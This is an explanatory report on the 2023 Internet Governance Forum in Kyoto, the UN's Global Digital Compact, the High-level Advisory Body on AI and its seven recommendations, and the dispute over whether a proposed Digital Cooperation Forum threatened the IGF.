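# The 2023 Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto and the UN debates over global AI governance

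## What was the UN deciding about digital policy when the IGF met in Kyoto?

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments, companies, civil society organisations and technical experts discuss internet policy. It does not negotiate texts or make decisions. Its eighteenth meeting took place in Kyoto from 8 to 12 October 2023, before two sets of negotiations that would affect the forum. In September 2024 governments were due to agree a Global Digital Compact, a set of principles and commitments on digital technology, including artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025 the UN's 193 member states, meeting in the General Assembly, would review the results of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the conference that had created the IGF. This review, known as WSIS+20, would also decide whether the forum continued, because its mandate expired that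 year.

On the first morning, Li Junhua, the UN Under-Secretary-General for Economic and Social Affairs, told participants that member states would review the forum's record in 2025 and "determine its future", according to the United Nations' *Opening Remarks at Opening Session of 18th Internet Governance Forum, Kyoto* (2023). Li then asked them whether the IGF had delivered on its mandate, how the internet could speed up the Sustainable Development Goals, and how the forum could best support the preparation and follow-up of the Compact. All participants could respond, but only governments would vote on the resulting decisions.

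### A forum without powers, by design

WSIS met in two phases, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. According to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, internet governance was among the issues that governments could not resolve in Geneva. Some governments wanted a larger and more equal say in governing the internet, especially its names and addresses, where the United States had a special historical position. Defenders of the existing arrangements feared the network would become less stable if an intergovernmental body took charge.

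The Tunis compromise promised governments "enhanced cooperation", a process through which they could carry out their role in international internet policy on an equal footing. It gave everyone, governments included, a forum. *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide*, from the trade outlet BTW Media, traces the drafts and finds that a chair's paper of September 2005 listed an intergovernmental council under the heading "Oversight" and a forum under a separate heading. Negotiators dropped the council and kept the forum. Drafts alone are weak evidence of intent, but here the adopted text supports the same reading.

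That text is the Tunis Agenda, the outcome of the second phase of the World Summit on the Information Society. In paragraph 72, the summit asked the UN Secretary-General to convene the IGF and gave the forum twelve tasks. Most involve discussion, advice or sharing information. The IGF is to discuss public policy issues (including the management of names and addresses), bring together bodies whose work overlaps, exchange information and good practice, advise on cheaper access in developing countries, and publish its proceedings. It is also to help build expertise in developing countries and help find solutions to problems that ordinary users face. The seventh task comes closest to a power, since it allows the IGF to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Under paragraph 77, the IGF has no oversight function, does not replace any existing institution, has no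 role in the internet's technical operation and cannot make binding decisions.

Governments also made the forum provisional, asking the Secretary-General to examine within five years whether it should continue. The General Assembly renewed the mandate in 2010 and again in 2015, and the second renewal covered the Kyoto meeting. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* of 16 December 2015 extended the mandate "for another 10 years" without expanding it, and asked for progress on working methods and on participation from developing countries.

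The UN Secretary-General convenes the IGF and appoints its Multistakeholder Advisory Group, whose 40 members drew up the Kyoto programme. Since 2022, the Secretary-General has also appointed a 15-member Leadership Panel meant to raise the forum's profile. A small secretariat does the daily work from the UN Office at Geneva, according to Digital Watch's *IGF established*, and is administratively part of the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), which Li heads.

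The IGF is funded from outside the UN's regular budget. The host country pays most of the cost of each annual meeting, and voluntary donations to a trust fund pay for the secretariat. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Summary* (2023) lists fourteen donors for that year, including the European Commission, the governments of Finland, the Netherlands and Switzerland, Meta, AT&T, and several organisations from the technical community, which runs the internet's names, numbers and standards. These organisations include ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, and the Number Resource Organization, which represents the regional address registries. Some of the bodies with the most to lose from a new intergovernmental authority were therefore helping to keep the IGF running.

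### Who speaks, who drafts, who decides

The terms "multistakeholder" and "multilateral" recur throughout the dispute. A process is multistakeholder if governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in their own right, and multilateral if governments make the decisions and at most consult the others.

Anyone could propose a session for the Kyoto meeting, and more than 800 proposals came in. The advisory group, drawn from all the stakeholder groups, chose among them. On panels, speakers from a ministry had the same standing as speakers from a two-person charity. Afterwards, each session's organisers summarised what they saw as its main points, and the secretariat used these summaries to draft the "Kyoto IGF Messages". Anyone could comment on the draft before the final version appeared. Participants did not vote on the messages, and governments were not obliged to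 act on them.

A General Assembly negotiation works differently from the IGF. Two ambassadors, called co-facilitators, write a draft, delegations of member states request changes, and the member states adopt the final text. Companies and campaigners can submit written contributions and speak at consultations the co-facilitators arrange, but governments decide whether to use any of their suggestions.

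Some multistakeholder bodies make decisions. ICANN sets policy for domain names, and engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force write the protocols the internet runs on. Governments don't have the final say in either body. The IGF is open like these bodies but has no power to make decisions, so a government risks little by attending or ignoring it.

UN texts usually use both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder". The Tunis Agenda calls for international management of the internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", with the full involvement of groups other than governments, and describes the IGF as both multilateral and multi-stakeholder. It reserves authority over internet-related public policy to states as their "sovereign right", but elsewhere calls for governments to develop policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". Ten years later, the UN General Assembly put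 both adjectives in one list. Both camps could therefore quote agreed language in the 2024 and 2025 negotiations.

### How the Compact came about

The Compact grew out of separate work begun in the Secretary-General's office. A High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation set up by António Guterres published its report, *The age of digital interdependence*, in June 2019, and Guterres followed it with a Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in 2020. That same year, member states' declaration on the UN's seventy-fifth anniversary included a pledge to improve digital cooperation. Guterres took up the pledge in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 report on the future of international cooperation, and proposed a Global Digital Compact for adoption at a Summit of the Future.

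The 2021 proposal left it fairly open who would agree on the Compact. *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the process by Digital Watch, an observatory of the Geneva-linked foundation Diplo, quotes a passage in which companies and civil society might join governments and the UN in a "multi-stakeholder digital technology track" to prepare for the summit. Two years later, the roles were more clearly defined, and the Compact was to be "initiated and led by Member States with the full participation of other stakeholders".

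The choice of venue explains much of this. The Summit of the Future was a General Assembly event, and the Assembly had asked its President to appoint co-facilitators for the preparations, according to the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). The Compact would be an annex to the summit's main document, the Pact for the Future. At the time of Kyoto, IISD (2023), a think tank that reports on UN negotiations, described the Pact as intergovernmentally negotiated. The Assembly's members, who adopt its texts, are states. Many at the IGF wanted wider participation in the drafting, but Digital Watch's report on the Kyoto meeting, *IGF 2023* (2023), called it unrealistic to expect the negotiators to copy the forum's methods. How much the co-facilitators would listen to people outside the negotiations was still negotiable.

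The first co-facilitators, from October 2022, were the UN ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden. They held one round of consultations for member states and observers, and others that included civil society, young people and academics, then companies and the technical community. Between March and June 2023 they ran eight "thematic deep-dives", including one on internet governance and one on AI. The office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy) collected written submissions until 30 April. In September they summed up what they had heard in an issues paper. They reported broad consensus that the IGF should keep a key role in internet governance, and added that the Compact should not duplicate existing forums, though the UN system had gaps to fill. Zambia replaced Rwanda as co-facilitator in October, the month of the Kyoto meeting.

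The Group of 77, the developing countries' negotiating bloc at the UN, had just called in its Havana Declaration for a Compact based on the Tunis Agenda and the Geneva principles of 2003, Digital Watch noted. These governments wanted to keep the old WSIS texts. The Compact and WSIS processes were formally separate but already hard to keep apart.

### Policy brief 5

Guterres gave the fullest statement of what the Compact might contain in policy brief 5 of the United Nations' *Our Common Agenda* series (2023). The brief is dated 25 April 2023, five days before the call for submissions closed, and the UN published it in May, before the last two of the eight deep-dives. Guterres could draw on more than a year of earlier consultations, but the last contributions could not have influenced the brief much.

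Guterres began with digital divides. He said that 2.7 billion people were still offline, that a few companies and states held data and its profits, and that public authorities were too weak to regulate either. He added that new technologies lacked even basic guardrails, and that a soft toy was harder to bring to market than an AI chatbot. He then made proposals under eight headings, including connectivity, human rights, the internet itself, data protection and AI, and sorted most of them by who should act. Among other things, he proposed that governments commit to avoiding blanket internet shutdowns, that the ITU raise its target for connectivity pledges to $100 billion by 2030, and that the UN human rights office support an advisory mechanism on digital rights.

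Two of the proposals were for new institutions whose work would be close to the IGF's. One was a high-level advisory body for AI, which Guterres set up within weeks of Kyoto without waiting for the Compact. Many IGF participants saw the other, a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up on the Compact, as a rival. The brief kept a place for the IGF, which would continue to support the Compact's aims on internet governance. But Guterres wrote in its conclusion that "the time for talking about the need for digital cooperation has long passed," which was less reassuring to people who had spent eighteen years in the IGF's annual discussions.

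### The Tech Envoy and UN DESA

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, handled much of the UN's side of this work, and his office was gathering views on the Compact's contents. Gill, a former Indian disarmament ambassador, had been executive director and co-lead of the 2019 panel at the start of the Compact's history, according to the World Economic Forum's short biography, *Amandeep Singh Gill*. He then taught at the Geneva Graduate Institute. The United Nations announced his appointment as envoy on 10 June 2022, according to its *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* (2022). He took over from an acting envoy, Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, and joined Guterres's senior leadership team at the rank of Under-Secretary-General, as the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his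 Envoy on Technology* (2022) reported.

The envoy's job was to lead the Secretary-General's technology initiatives, coordinate the many UN agencies with digital programmes, and deal with governments, companies and others outside the UN. UN DESA is a standing department with a broad economic and social remit, and the IGF is one of its many responsibilities. Li, the senior official responsible for the forum, held the same rank as Gill, who was responsible for the Compact that might change the forum's place.

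Gill's office coordinated; it had no large programmes to run. The sums were modest even after the Compact existed. For 2025 the Secretary-General asked for an additional $3,290,400 to carry out everything in the Compact that needed new money, the United Nations budget advisers recorded. That request included plans for a permanent successor to the envoy's office, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose tasks, listed in CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, again centre on advice, dialogue and coordination. (CADE is a civil society project on digital governance.)

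### Dates from 2003 to 2025

The sequence ends with WSIS+20. Governments adopted its outcome by consensus, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The outcome made the IGF permanent, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. Like the Compact, the review followed the Assembly's rules of procedure, as stated in the preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

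| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2003 | First phase of WSIS, in Geneva, ends without agreement on internet governance |
| November 2005 | Second phase, in Tunis, creates the IGF |
| 2006 | Greece hosts the first IGF, in Athens |
| 16 December 2015 | General Assembly extends the IGF's mandate by ten years |
| June 2019 | High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation reports |
| 2020 | Guterres issues the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation |
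| 2021 | Guterres proposes the Compact in *Our Common Agenda* |
| June 2022 | Guterres appoints Gill as Tech Envoy |
| October 2022 | Rwanda and Sweden take charge of the Compact consultations |
| May 2023 | UN publishes policy brief 5 |
| 8–12 October 2023 | IGF meets in Kyoto |
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres launches the AI Advisory Body |
| 22 September 2024 | Member states adopt the Compact |
| 17 December 2025 | WSIS+20 makes the IGF permanent |

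### The size of the Kyoto meeting

The Kyoto meeting drew a record 6,279 people in person and a little over 3,000 more online, which fits the Japanese minister's total of "more than 9,000". The most often cited figure is higher. In a foreword to the Internet Governance Forum report, Li wrote that 11,145 people "actively participated", but the report's own statistics list that as the number of registrations.

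The number of countries is less certain. Li put it at 175, while the statistical pages give 178 for on-site participants. The higher figure may instead count the countries of everyone who registered, because 178 is 92 per cent of the UN's membership, the same share those pages give for registrations.

The programme had 355 sessions, including 45 events on the day before the opening and 44 lightning talks. Two thirds of the participants were newcomers. Of all participants, 57 per cent came from the Asia-Pacific region and 8 per cent from Africa. The private sector made up 37 per cent, civil society 24 per cent, governments 16 per cent and the technical community 14 per cent.

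## What did UN officials say about AI in Kyoto, and what did the advisory body propose?

António Guterres mentioned AI in only one sentence of the *Secretary-General's video message to the Internet Governance Forum* (2023), which participants heard on 9 October. He said he was appointing a High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Advisory Body), which would make preliminary recommendations by the end of the year. Most of the message was about the internet. Guterres called for work to connect the people still offline, a human rights approach to digital cooperation, and "elevating and better aligning" the work of the IGF and other digital bodies. He said the internet's multistakeholder institutions needed "more support, not less". He also wanted governments, companies and civil society to meet regularly to follow up on the Global Digital Compact's commitments, but did not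 name the Digital Cooperation Forum he had proposed for that purpose.

### A body that did not wait for the Compact

Guterres first suggested an AI advisory body in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, according to the United Nations' nominations page, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. In policy brief 5, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), he asked member states to establish the body as part of the Compact. Under paragraph 53, its members could include government experts, UN agencies, companies, academics and civil society groups. They would meet regularly, consider the AI rules emerging in different regions and industries, and suggest options for international standards where relevant.

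Guterres argued in the brief that companies were racing to sell AI systems before their outputs were explainable or reliable. More than 100 sets of ethical principles for AI already existed. He wrote that they had many ideas in common but needed to work across borders. He also wrote that industry self-regulation was not enough.

Guterres set up the advisory body himself. If he had left the matter to member states, the body could not have existed before they adopted the Compact in September 2024. Nominations closed on 31 August 2023 and a call for short background papers closed on 30 September, so the people in Kyoto were hearing about a decision he had already made. He launched the body in New York on 26 October. Its first meeting was due the next day, according to the United Nations press release on the launch.

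Acting alone gained Guterres about eleven months. It also let the experts contribute to the Compact talks, which a body created by the Compact could not have done. He said in the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the recommendations would feed into the negotiations.

This meant weaker backing from governments, which had not voted for the body and were free to ignore it. Its members served in a personal capacity, so even a serving minister could not commit anyone else. Guterres convened it for twelve months, whereas the brief had described regular meetings with no end date. On an early page titled *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, the UN also appealed for outside support for the body's operations and secretariat. Still, the body described in paragraph 53 could only advise, and governments would have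 had to approve any permanent institution in either case.

### Open Forum 78

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Tech Envoy, gave more detail on 10 October at Open Forum 78, a one-hour session that his office ran with the UN human rights office and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The organisers promised in the session plan, the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Regulation and Governance at the Multilateral Level* (2023), to share the results with UN bodies working on AI. The Forum posted only uncorrected captions of the discussion. They garble names and some sentences, but the main arguments are clear.

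Gill said the UN had received about 1,800 nominations through governments and an open call. He said the interim report was due by the end of the year because talks on the Compact would resume early in 2024 and then become negotiations, and the report would give the negotiators expert material on AI. The members could then consult more widely, including with those running the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and Britain's forthcoming AI summit. Gill called such efforts "essential building blocks", but thought an issue concerning all humanity belonged in a universal forum. He also wanted a "credible and independent assessment of AI risks", because politics and economic interests could drive the discussion of risk.

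Peggy Hicks of the UN human rights office, who moderated, saw less need to wait. She said governments and others already used AI in sensitive areas such as law enforcement, and governments needed to apply the existing recommendations on mass surveillance. A participant from Brazil asked how global regulation, which is slow, could deal with an urgent problem. "Making a treaty isn't going to get us there," Hicks replied, since any treaty would be out of date by the time states had agreed on it. She proposed building piece by piece, starting with an authoritative observatory to track risks and incidents, followed by guidance for governments and help in applying it. Some measures could come sooner. For example, companies had made voluntary commitments on marking AI-generated images, and Hicks wanted these to become enforceable.

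Gbenga Sesan, a Nigerian member of the IGF's Leadership Panel, said that during an AI panel at the opening, someone sitting behind him had told him to look at the stage because there was no diversity on it. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 High Level Session V on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) probably summarises that panel. It lists 13 people, three of whom worked for Google or Meta. The complaint was right about Africa, since none of the 13 represented an African government or organisation, but it was overstated, since the list included speakers from Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and the Philippines.

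Sesan wanted diversity in how AI is built as well as on panels. He recalled that a system at a demonstration not far from Kyoto had placed him on the wrong continent and classified him as very angry, when he was only speaking as loudly as he would at home. He also pointed out that many African countries still had no data protection framework, though their governments were already planning massive data projects.

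UNESCO's 193 member states had already adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence two years earlier, which Gill had helped to draft. Gabriela Ramos, an assistant director-general of UNESCO, said 40 countries were now putting it into practice. UNESCO had developed a method for assessing whether a country's laws and institutions were ready. Ramos also wanted developers to assess the effects of major AI systems on ethics and human rights before selling them, which many were not doing. The recommendation is not legally binding, so UNESCO can help governments with these assessments but cannot compel companies to carry them out.

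Owen Larter of Microsoft suggested two international bodies as models. The International Civil Aviation Organization develops safety standards that national governments put into effect, and Larter thought global AI standards could work similarly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, had shown how to use evidence to build consensus on risk. The IPCC is easier to copy because aviation standards rest on a treaty, the Chicago Convention, and Hicks thought a treaty on AI would take too long.

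Gill left before the questions, and a colleague from his office took his place. This official said that, based on a word count of submissions to the Compact consultations, groups of richer countries focused on human rights, while poorer countries wrote more about the digital divide. The official gave no figures, and word counts are a crude measure of priorities. The official argued that to get 193 governments to agree in the coming negotiations, the UN would have to treat work, education and living standards as human rights too, and consider taxation, trade and intellectual property alongside regulation. Hicks agreed that the digital divide was itself a human rights issue.

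### What the IGF's own AI sessions asked for

The organisers of the main session on AI, also on 10 October, had larger ambitions for the forum. In their plan, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 Main Session on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), they asked how the IGF could be the "intermediary" in creating a global framework, and how it could build or equip the organisations that would monitor compliance. The IGF was an unlikely candidate for this because it has no power to make binding decisions. The speakers included a US State Department official, OpenAI's head of international policy and Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo. In their much more general conclusions, the rapporteurs recorded support for inclusive governance, technical standards and certification, rules that adapt to the technology, and training, but no answer on the IGF's own role.

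The Policy Network on AI, a working group launched in May 2023, held seven open online meetings, with an average of 60 participants, and wrote a report on how different countries' AI rules could work together, on gender and race, and on the environment. The Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists two main requests from the network's Kyoto session: a global education initiative on AI for everyone, including children, and more accountability across the AI value chain. It also records a hope of influencing the G7. Nobuhisa Nishigata, a Japanese official on the panel, said the report could bring perspectives from the Global South into the Hiroshima process.

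According to the AI passage of the Kyoto IGF Messages, the forum's summary, participants wanted closer collaboration among AI initiatives to avoid inconsistent policies, regulation as well as voluntary codes, clear responsibilities for everyone involved in developing AI, and labels on AI-generated content. The passage also says that high-level dialogues and "curated expert groups" need to be balanced with dialogues "open to all", which is clearly relevant to the AI Advisory Body, though the message does not mention it.

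The Kyoto discussions are hard to trace in the advisory body's later work. Its members named the IGF in their final report as an existing place for discussion. They shared the Kyoto participants' concern about conflicting rules, but Guterres had already raised it in Policy Brief 5, months before the Kyoto meeting. They also proposed online AI courses for students, young researchers, social entrepreneurs and officials, whereas the Policy Network had requested education for all. Their seven recommendations do not include labels for AI-generated content.

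The policy brief, by contrast, visibly influenced the Kyoto meeting. Members of parliament there called for AI governance with "transparency, fairness and accountability at the core", which is almost exactly Guterres's wording. Two weeks later, some people from the forum joined the new body, including Ema and Mohamed Farahat, vice-chair of the advisory group of the North Africa IGF. They may have brought ideas from Kyoto, but the meeting did not lead to their membership, because nominations had closed in August.

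### Who sat on the advisory body

Sources give the body 32, 38 or 39 members. The smaller numbers come from the planning stage. The United Nations first intended to appoint up to 32 experts, and a later version of the UN page listed "up to 38", according to a copy on the library blog Stephen's Lighthouse, *High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*. The official list, the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), has 39 names, including Gill's. The members came from 33 countries, and the UN chose them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*.

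eTrade for all's *Governing AI for Humanity* lists the co-chairs as Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google's parent company, Alphabet. The members included OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, two professors from China and one academic from Russia. Others came from campaigning or research organisations, including Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation Pakistan and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Six of the 39 members are listed under African countries, so Africa was better represented on the body than on the stage in Kyoto.

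### From seven functions to seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body met its year-end deadline, publishing its thirty-page interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), on 21 December. The law professor David Kaye (2024) noted in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report* that it appeared "a mere two months" after the body's formation.

In its interim report, the advisory body set out five principles, among them that AI should be governed inclusively and in the public interest, and that its governance should be based on human rights law. It also listed seven functions that international institutions might perform, ranked by how much authority each would need. Scanning for future risks and building scientific consensus would need the least, followed by developing common standards and sharing data, computing power and talent, and then by reporting and peer review. Setting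 norms and enforcing compliance would need the most. The body had not yet decided which institutions should perform these functions.

In 2024 the members consulted more widely, holding 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts. They also received over 250 written submissions and surveyed about 350 people on risks and 120 on opportunities. The United Nations announced the final report in a press release on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Compact, so the interim report was the only one the body had published for nearly all of the negotiations.

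*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, identified three gaps in AI governance. The first was in representation. The report examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the G7's and the declaration from Britain's summit, and found that seven countries had joined all of them while 118, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. Because this count leaves out UNESCO's recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI, it shows that most countries were outside the smaller groups setting the agenda, not that they were outside AI diplomacy altogether. The second gap was in coordination, both between these initiatives and among UN agencies with separate mandates. The third was in implementation, since many countries lacked the money, skills or institutions to act on what they had agreed.

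The members made seven recommendations to fill these gaps:

- **An international scientific panel.** Perhaps 30 to 50 experts, serving in a personal capacity, would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks, quarterly digests on uses for development, and extra reports when new risks appeared. They would mostly assess existing research. The aim was to reduce the advantage in knowledge that companies with expensive laboratories have over everyone else, and to include scientists from countries that existing assessments leave out. This is close to the independent assessment Gill had described and the IPCC model Larter had favoured. Governments created such a panel in August 2025, as Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington recounts.

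- **A policy dialogue on AI governance.** Governments and other stakeholders would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings, compare their policies, discuss the panel's reports and voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. This was the main answer to the representation gap, since every member state could take part.

- **An AI standards exchange.** Standards organisations had published many technical standards for AI without agreeing what words such as "fairness" and "safety" mean. The exchange would keep a register of definitions and standards, evaluate them and identify where new ones were needed.

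- **A capacity development network.** Training centres affiliated with the UN would share teachers, computing power and data with officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs. By the members' rough measure, none of the 100 leading computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country.

- **A global fund for AI.** It would pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools in countries that could not obtain them otherwise. The members cited estimates of $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind from companies. Raising it would be difficult. Companies had given the UN's existing Joint SDG Fund, which supports the Sustainable Development Goals, only $83,155 since 2017.

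- **A global AI data framework.** A UN body such as the Commission on International Trade Law would begin work on common definitions, standards for recording where training data comes from, and model contracts for sharing data across borders. The members wanted to help regions and languages with little usable data, and to align different countries' data protection rules. They did not propose any new data rights.

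- **An AI office in the UN Secretariat.** A small staff reporting to the Secretary-General would support the other six proposals and coordinate the UN's own work on AI. The members counted 29 documents on AI from the UN and related organisations, none of them binding, which had grown up without an overall strategy.

### Objections and replies

Some of those consulted thought coordination was not enough and asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth". The members considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one. Monitoring and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, according to the feedback they received, and nobody had yet made the case for such powers over AI as a technology. They added that this might change if the risks became more acute. In Kyoto, Hicks had reached a similar view of treaties, but she wanted enforceable rules on specific problems in the meantime,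 which the seven recommendations do not include.

Many organisations also wanted ways to hold companies responsible for biased or harmful AI, and action against concentrated market power. The members put human rights at the centre of their approach and suggested workshops on subjects such as competition law. These measures would do little directly for a person harmed by an AI system. The report lists remedies for harm among the harder functions that a stronger institution might take on later.

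The advisory body's membership raises a question about its independence. Gill had warned in Kyoto that economic interests could distort the discussion of risk, and the body then included senior staff of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, one of them as co-chair. But the companies' experts knew the technology well, were a small minority, and did not formally represent their employers. The final report was a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point. The conflict of interest remains, but it matters less for a temporary advisory group than it would for the scientific panel.

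The advisory body gave little space to the most extreme risks. In policy brief 5, Guterres had asked member states to consider a fund for research on existential risks from AI, and to launch an urgent joint research effort on AI safety with industry. The advisory body consulted both people who feared human extinction and people who expected boundless benefits. Its members could not say which future was more likely, and chose to concentrate on near-term risks and opportunities.

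The recommendation for a policy dialogue was the most sensitive one for the IGF, because the forum already held a similar discussion every year and AI had been a major subject in Kyoto. The advisory body's members replied that the UN had no mandated dialogue on AI governance that reliably included every country. They listed the IGF's annual meeting, along with events run by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's trade and development body, as places for further discussion in addition to the formal sessions.

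## Why did many participants see the Compact as a threat to the IGF?

Much of the unease in Kyoto came from Guterres's 2023 proposal for a Digital Cooperation Forum, which appeared in paragraphs 61 to 68 of the United Nations policy brief on the Global Digital Compact. The forum looked like competition for the IGF, as did the AI dialogue that the advisory body recommended a year later.

### The hub and its spokes

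Guterres wanted the Summit of the Future to ask him to convene the new forum every year. Governments, companies and civil society groups would review how far they had carried out the Compact, share lessons, look for gaps in policy and suggest priorities. They would not negotiate texts. UN staff would write a yearly progress report from contributions that anyone could submit online. An advisory group whose membership changed every two years would help set the agenda.

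He described both the forum and its advisory group as "tripartite", but the three parties were different. In the forum, they were governments, companies and civil society. In the advisory group, they were states, "non-State" members and the UN itself, which would have put companies, campaigners and network engineers in a single party.

The IGF and other existing meetings would continue, with the Digital Cooperation Forum as their hub. The IGF's Leadership Panel could report the results of the IGF's yearly meeting to the hub. The IGF would formally lose nothing, but most of the hub's six tasks closely resembled items in the IGF's 2005 mandate, such as helping separate bodies talk to one another, exchanging good practice and identifying new problems. The exception was reviewing the Compact, though the IGF already had the similar task of assessing how well internet governance reflected the WSIS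 principles.

In 2023, a ministry that wanted to know how to block illegal websites without breaking domain names for people abroad could raise the question at the IGF and take the technical side to ICANN or the Internet Engineering Task Force. Under Guterres's design, its officials would have gone to the same places, but the Leadership Panel would then have passed on the IGF's conclusions, and participants at the hub would have compared them with the Compact's commitments.

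Now suppose the ministry wanted to know what tests a chatbot should pass before a company sells it. In 2023 it could have asked in several places within the UN, but there was no main one. The ITU held a yearly AI for Good summit, UNESCO had a forum on AI ethics, and the IGF ran its own AI sessions. Guterres treated AI as a gap in the system. Under his plan, the AI Advisory Body would have organised an exchange of national and industry experience, and could then have helped prepare the discussion at the hub. In these paragraphs he tied the IGF to internet governance and gave it no part in AI.

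The IGF's leaders disputed that division. In their letter of 16 October 2023, *The United Nations' Internet Governance Forum stands ready to accept the responsibilities*, they argued that "digital cooperation" meant essentially the same as "internet governance" in the Tunis Agenda. The Agenda defines internet governance as the rules and programmes that shape the internet's evolution and use. This definition arguably covers a chatbot that people use online, but less clearly covers an AI system inside a weapon or an X-ray machine.

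### Duplication, money and trust

Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, saw no strong reason why the IGF could not follow up the Compact itself. Its staff wrote in *Food for thought* (2023) that the new forum largely duplicated the IGF's functions and might be closed to civil society. They added that the IGF would need more money to take on the work.

The Leadership Panel also worried about money. Its members met in Geneva in July 2023 and agreed to argue that expanding the IGF would be easier than creating a body that would "compete for resources", according to the minutes published by the IGF (2023). This fear had some basis, because Guterres had suggested a trust fund to support participation in the Compact's follow-up, and the fund would probably have relied on many of the IGF's donors.

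In August, the advisory network of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 governments, sent the coalition's members a list of concerns, *FOC-AN Proactive Advice* (2023). The advisers could not tell whether the new forum would replace the IGF, and saw no value in exchanging a multistakeholder forum for one "inherently rooted in multilateralism". They also accused Guterres of treating the multistakeholder model as nonexistent. That was unfair, since he had written that long-established multistakeholder institutions govern the internet, and had named the IGF and ICANN among those that should continue. Their worry about who would be in charge was better founded. Guterres wanted member states to drive the framework, and participants in the new forum would have spent their time on commitments that governments had negotiated, whereas participants at the IGF propose the sessions themselves.

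The advisers distrusted the process too. The consultation on internet governance on 13 April drew more than 500 experts from about 100 countries, according to CircleID's *UN and the Global Digital Compact* (2023). Guterres's brief, which proposed a different forum, is dated twelve days later. The organisers had cut the thematic consultations from six hours to three, starting with the one on human rights, and civil society groups complained that states, UN agencies and companies got preference as speakers. The advisers also thought New York diplomats were mostly generalists with little experience of working with outsiders. This distrust helps explain why people saw a vague proposal as hostile, though it was not about the IGF itself.

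In an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, feared that Russia, China and other authoritarian governments would use a UN forum to promote a censored internet. She recalled that democracies had resisted them at an ITU meeting in Dubai a decade earlier. The comparison is loose, because governments in Dubai were negotiating a treaty, while participants in the Digital Cooperation Forum would not have negotiated anything. Alexander also presented the advisory network's paper as an example of democracies joining forces, although it was advice to democratic governments, not a statement by them.

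After Kyoto she judged support for the new forum "non-existent" and noted that the Compact's co-facilitators had left the forum out of their three-page summary of the consultations. But the co-facilitators had asked for regular review and follow-up of the Compact without saying who would do it.

### Three stakeholder groups or more?

On 19 June 2023 Gill spoke at EuroDIG, a European counterpart of the IGF. EuroDIG's *Let's promote the European vision for digital governance and cooperation* (2023) records that participants in a workshop there had already warned that the new forum might duplicate existing processes. Gill said that preparation of the forum would be "tripartite", with governments, companies and civil society as the three groups, and that civil society "includes all the actors from the technical community".

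Two months later, the heads of three technical organisations objected: Sally Costerton of ICANN, Paul Wilson of APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, and John Curran of ARIN, its North American counterpart. In *The Global Digital Compact*, Costerton, Wilson and Curran (2023) called the Compact a "top-down attempt" to minimise the technical community's role. They argued that the organisations that keep the internet running do a different job from civil society, and that UN texts had recognised this since 2005. An earlier draft, circulated in the AFTLD mailing list's *Heads up*, also quotes Gill's preceding sentence, in which he calls the proposed body "a multistakeholder forum". The published version omits that sentence, which makes his remark look more like a rejection of the whole model.

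Their appeal to the Tunis Agenda is weaker than they made it sound. Paragraph 35 of WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) lists states, the private sector, civil society, intergovernmental organisations and international organisations, but not the technical community. In paragraph 36, governments recognised the contribution of the academic and technical communities "within those stakeholder groups mentioned in paragraph 35". Costerton and colleagues took this to mean that the technical community is a specific stakeholder which contributes to the work of every group. The more natural reading is that its members already belong to the other groups, so that an engineer at a telephone company, for example, would count as private sector.

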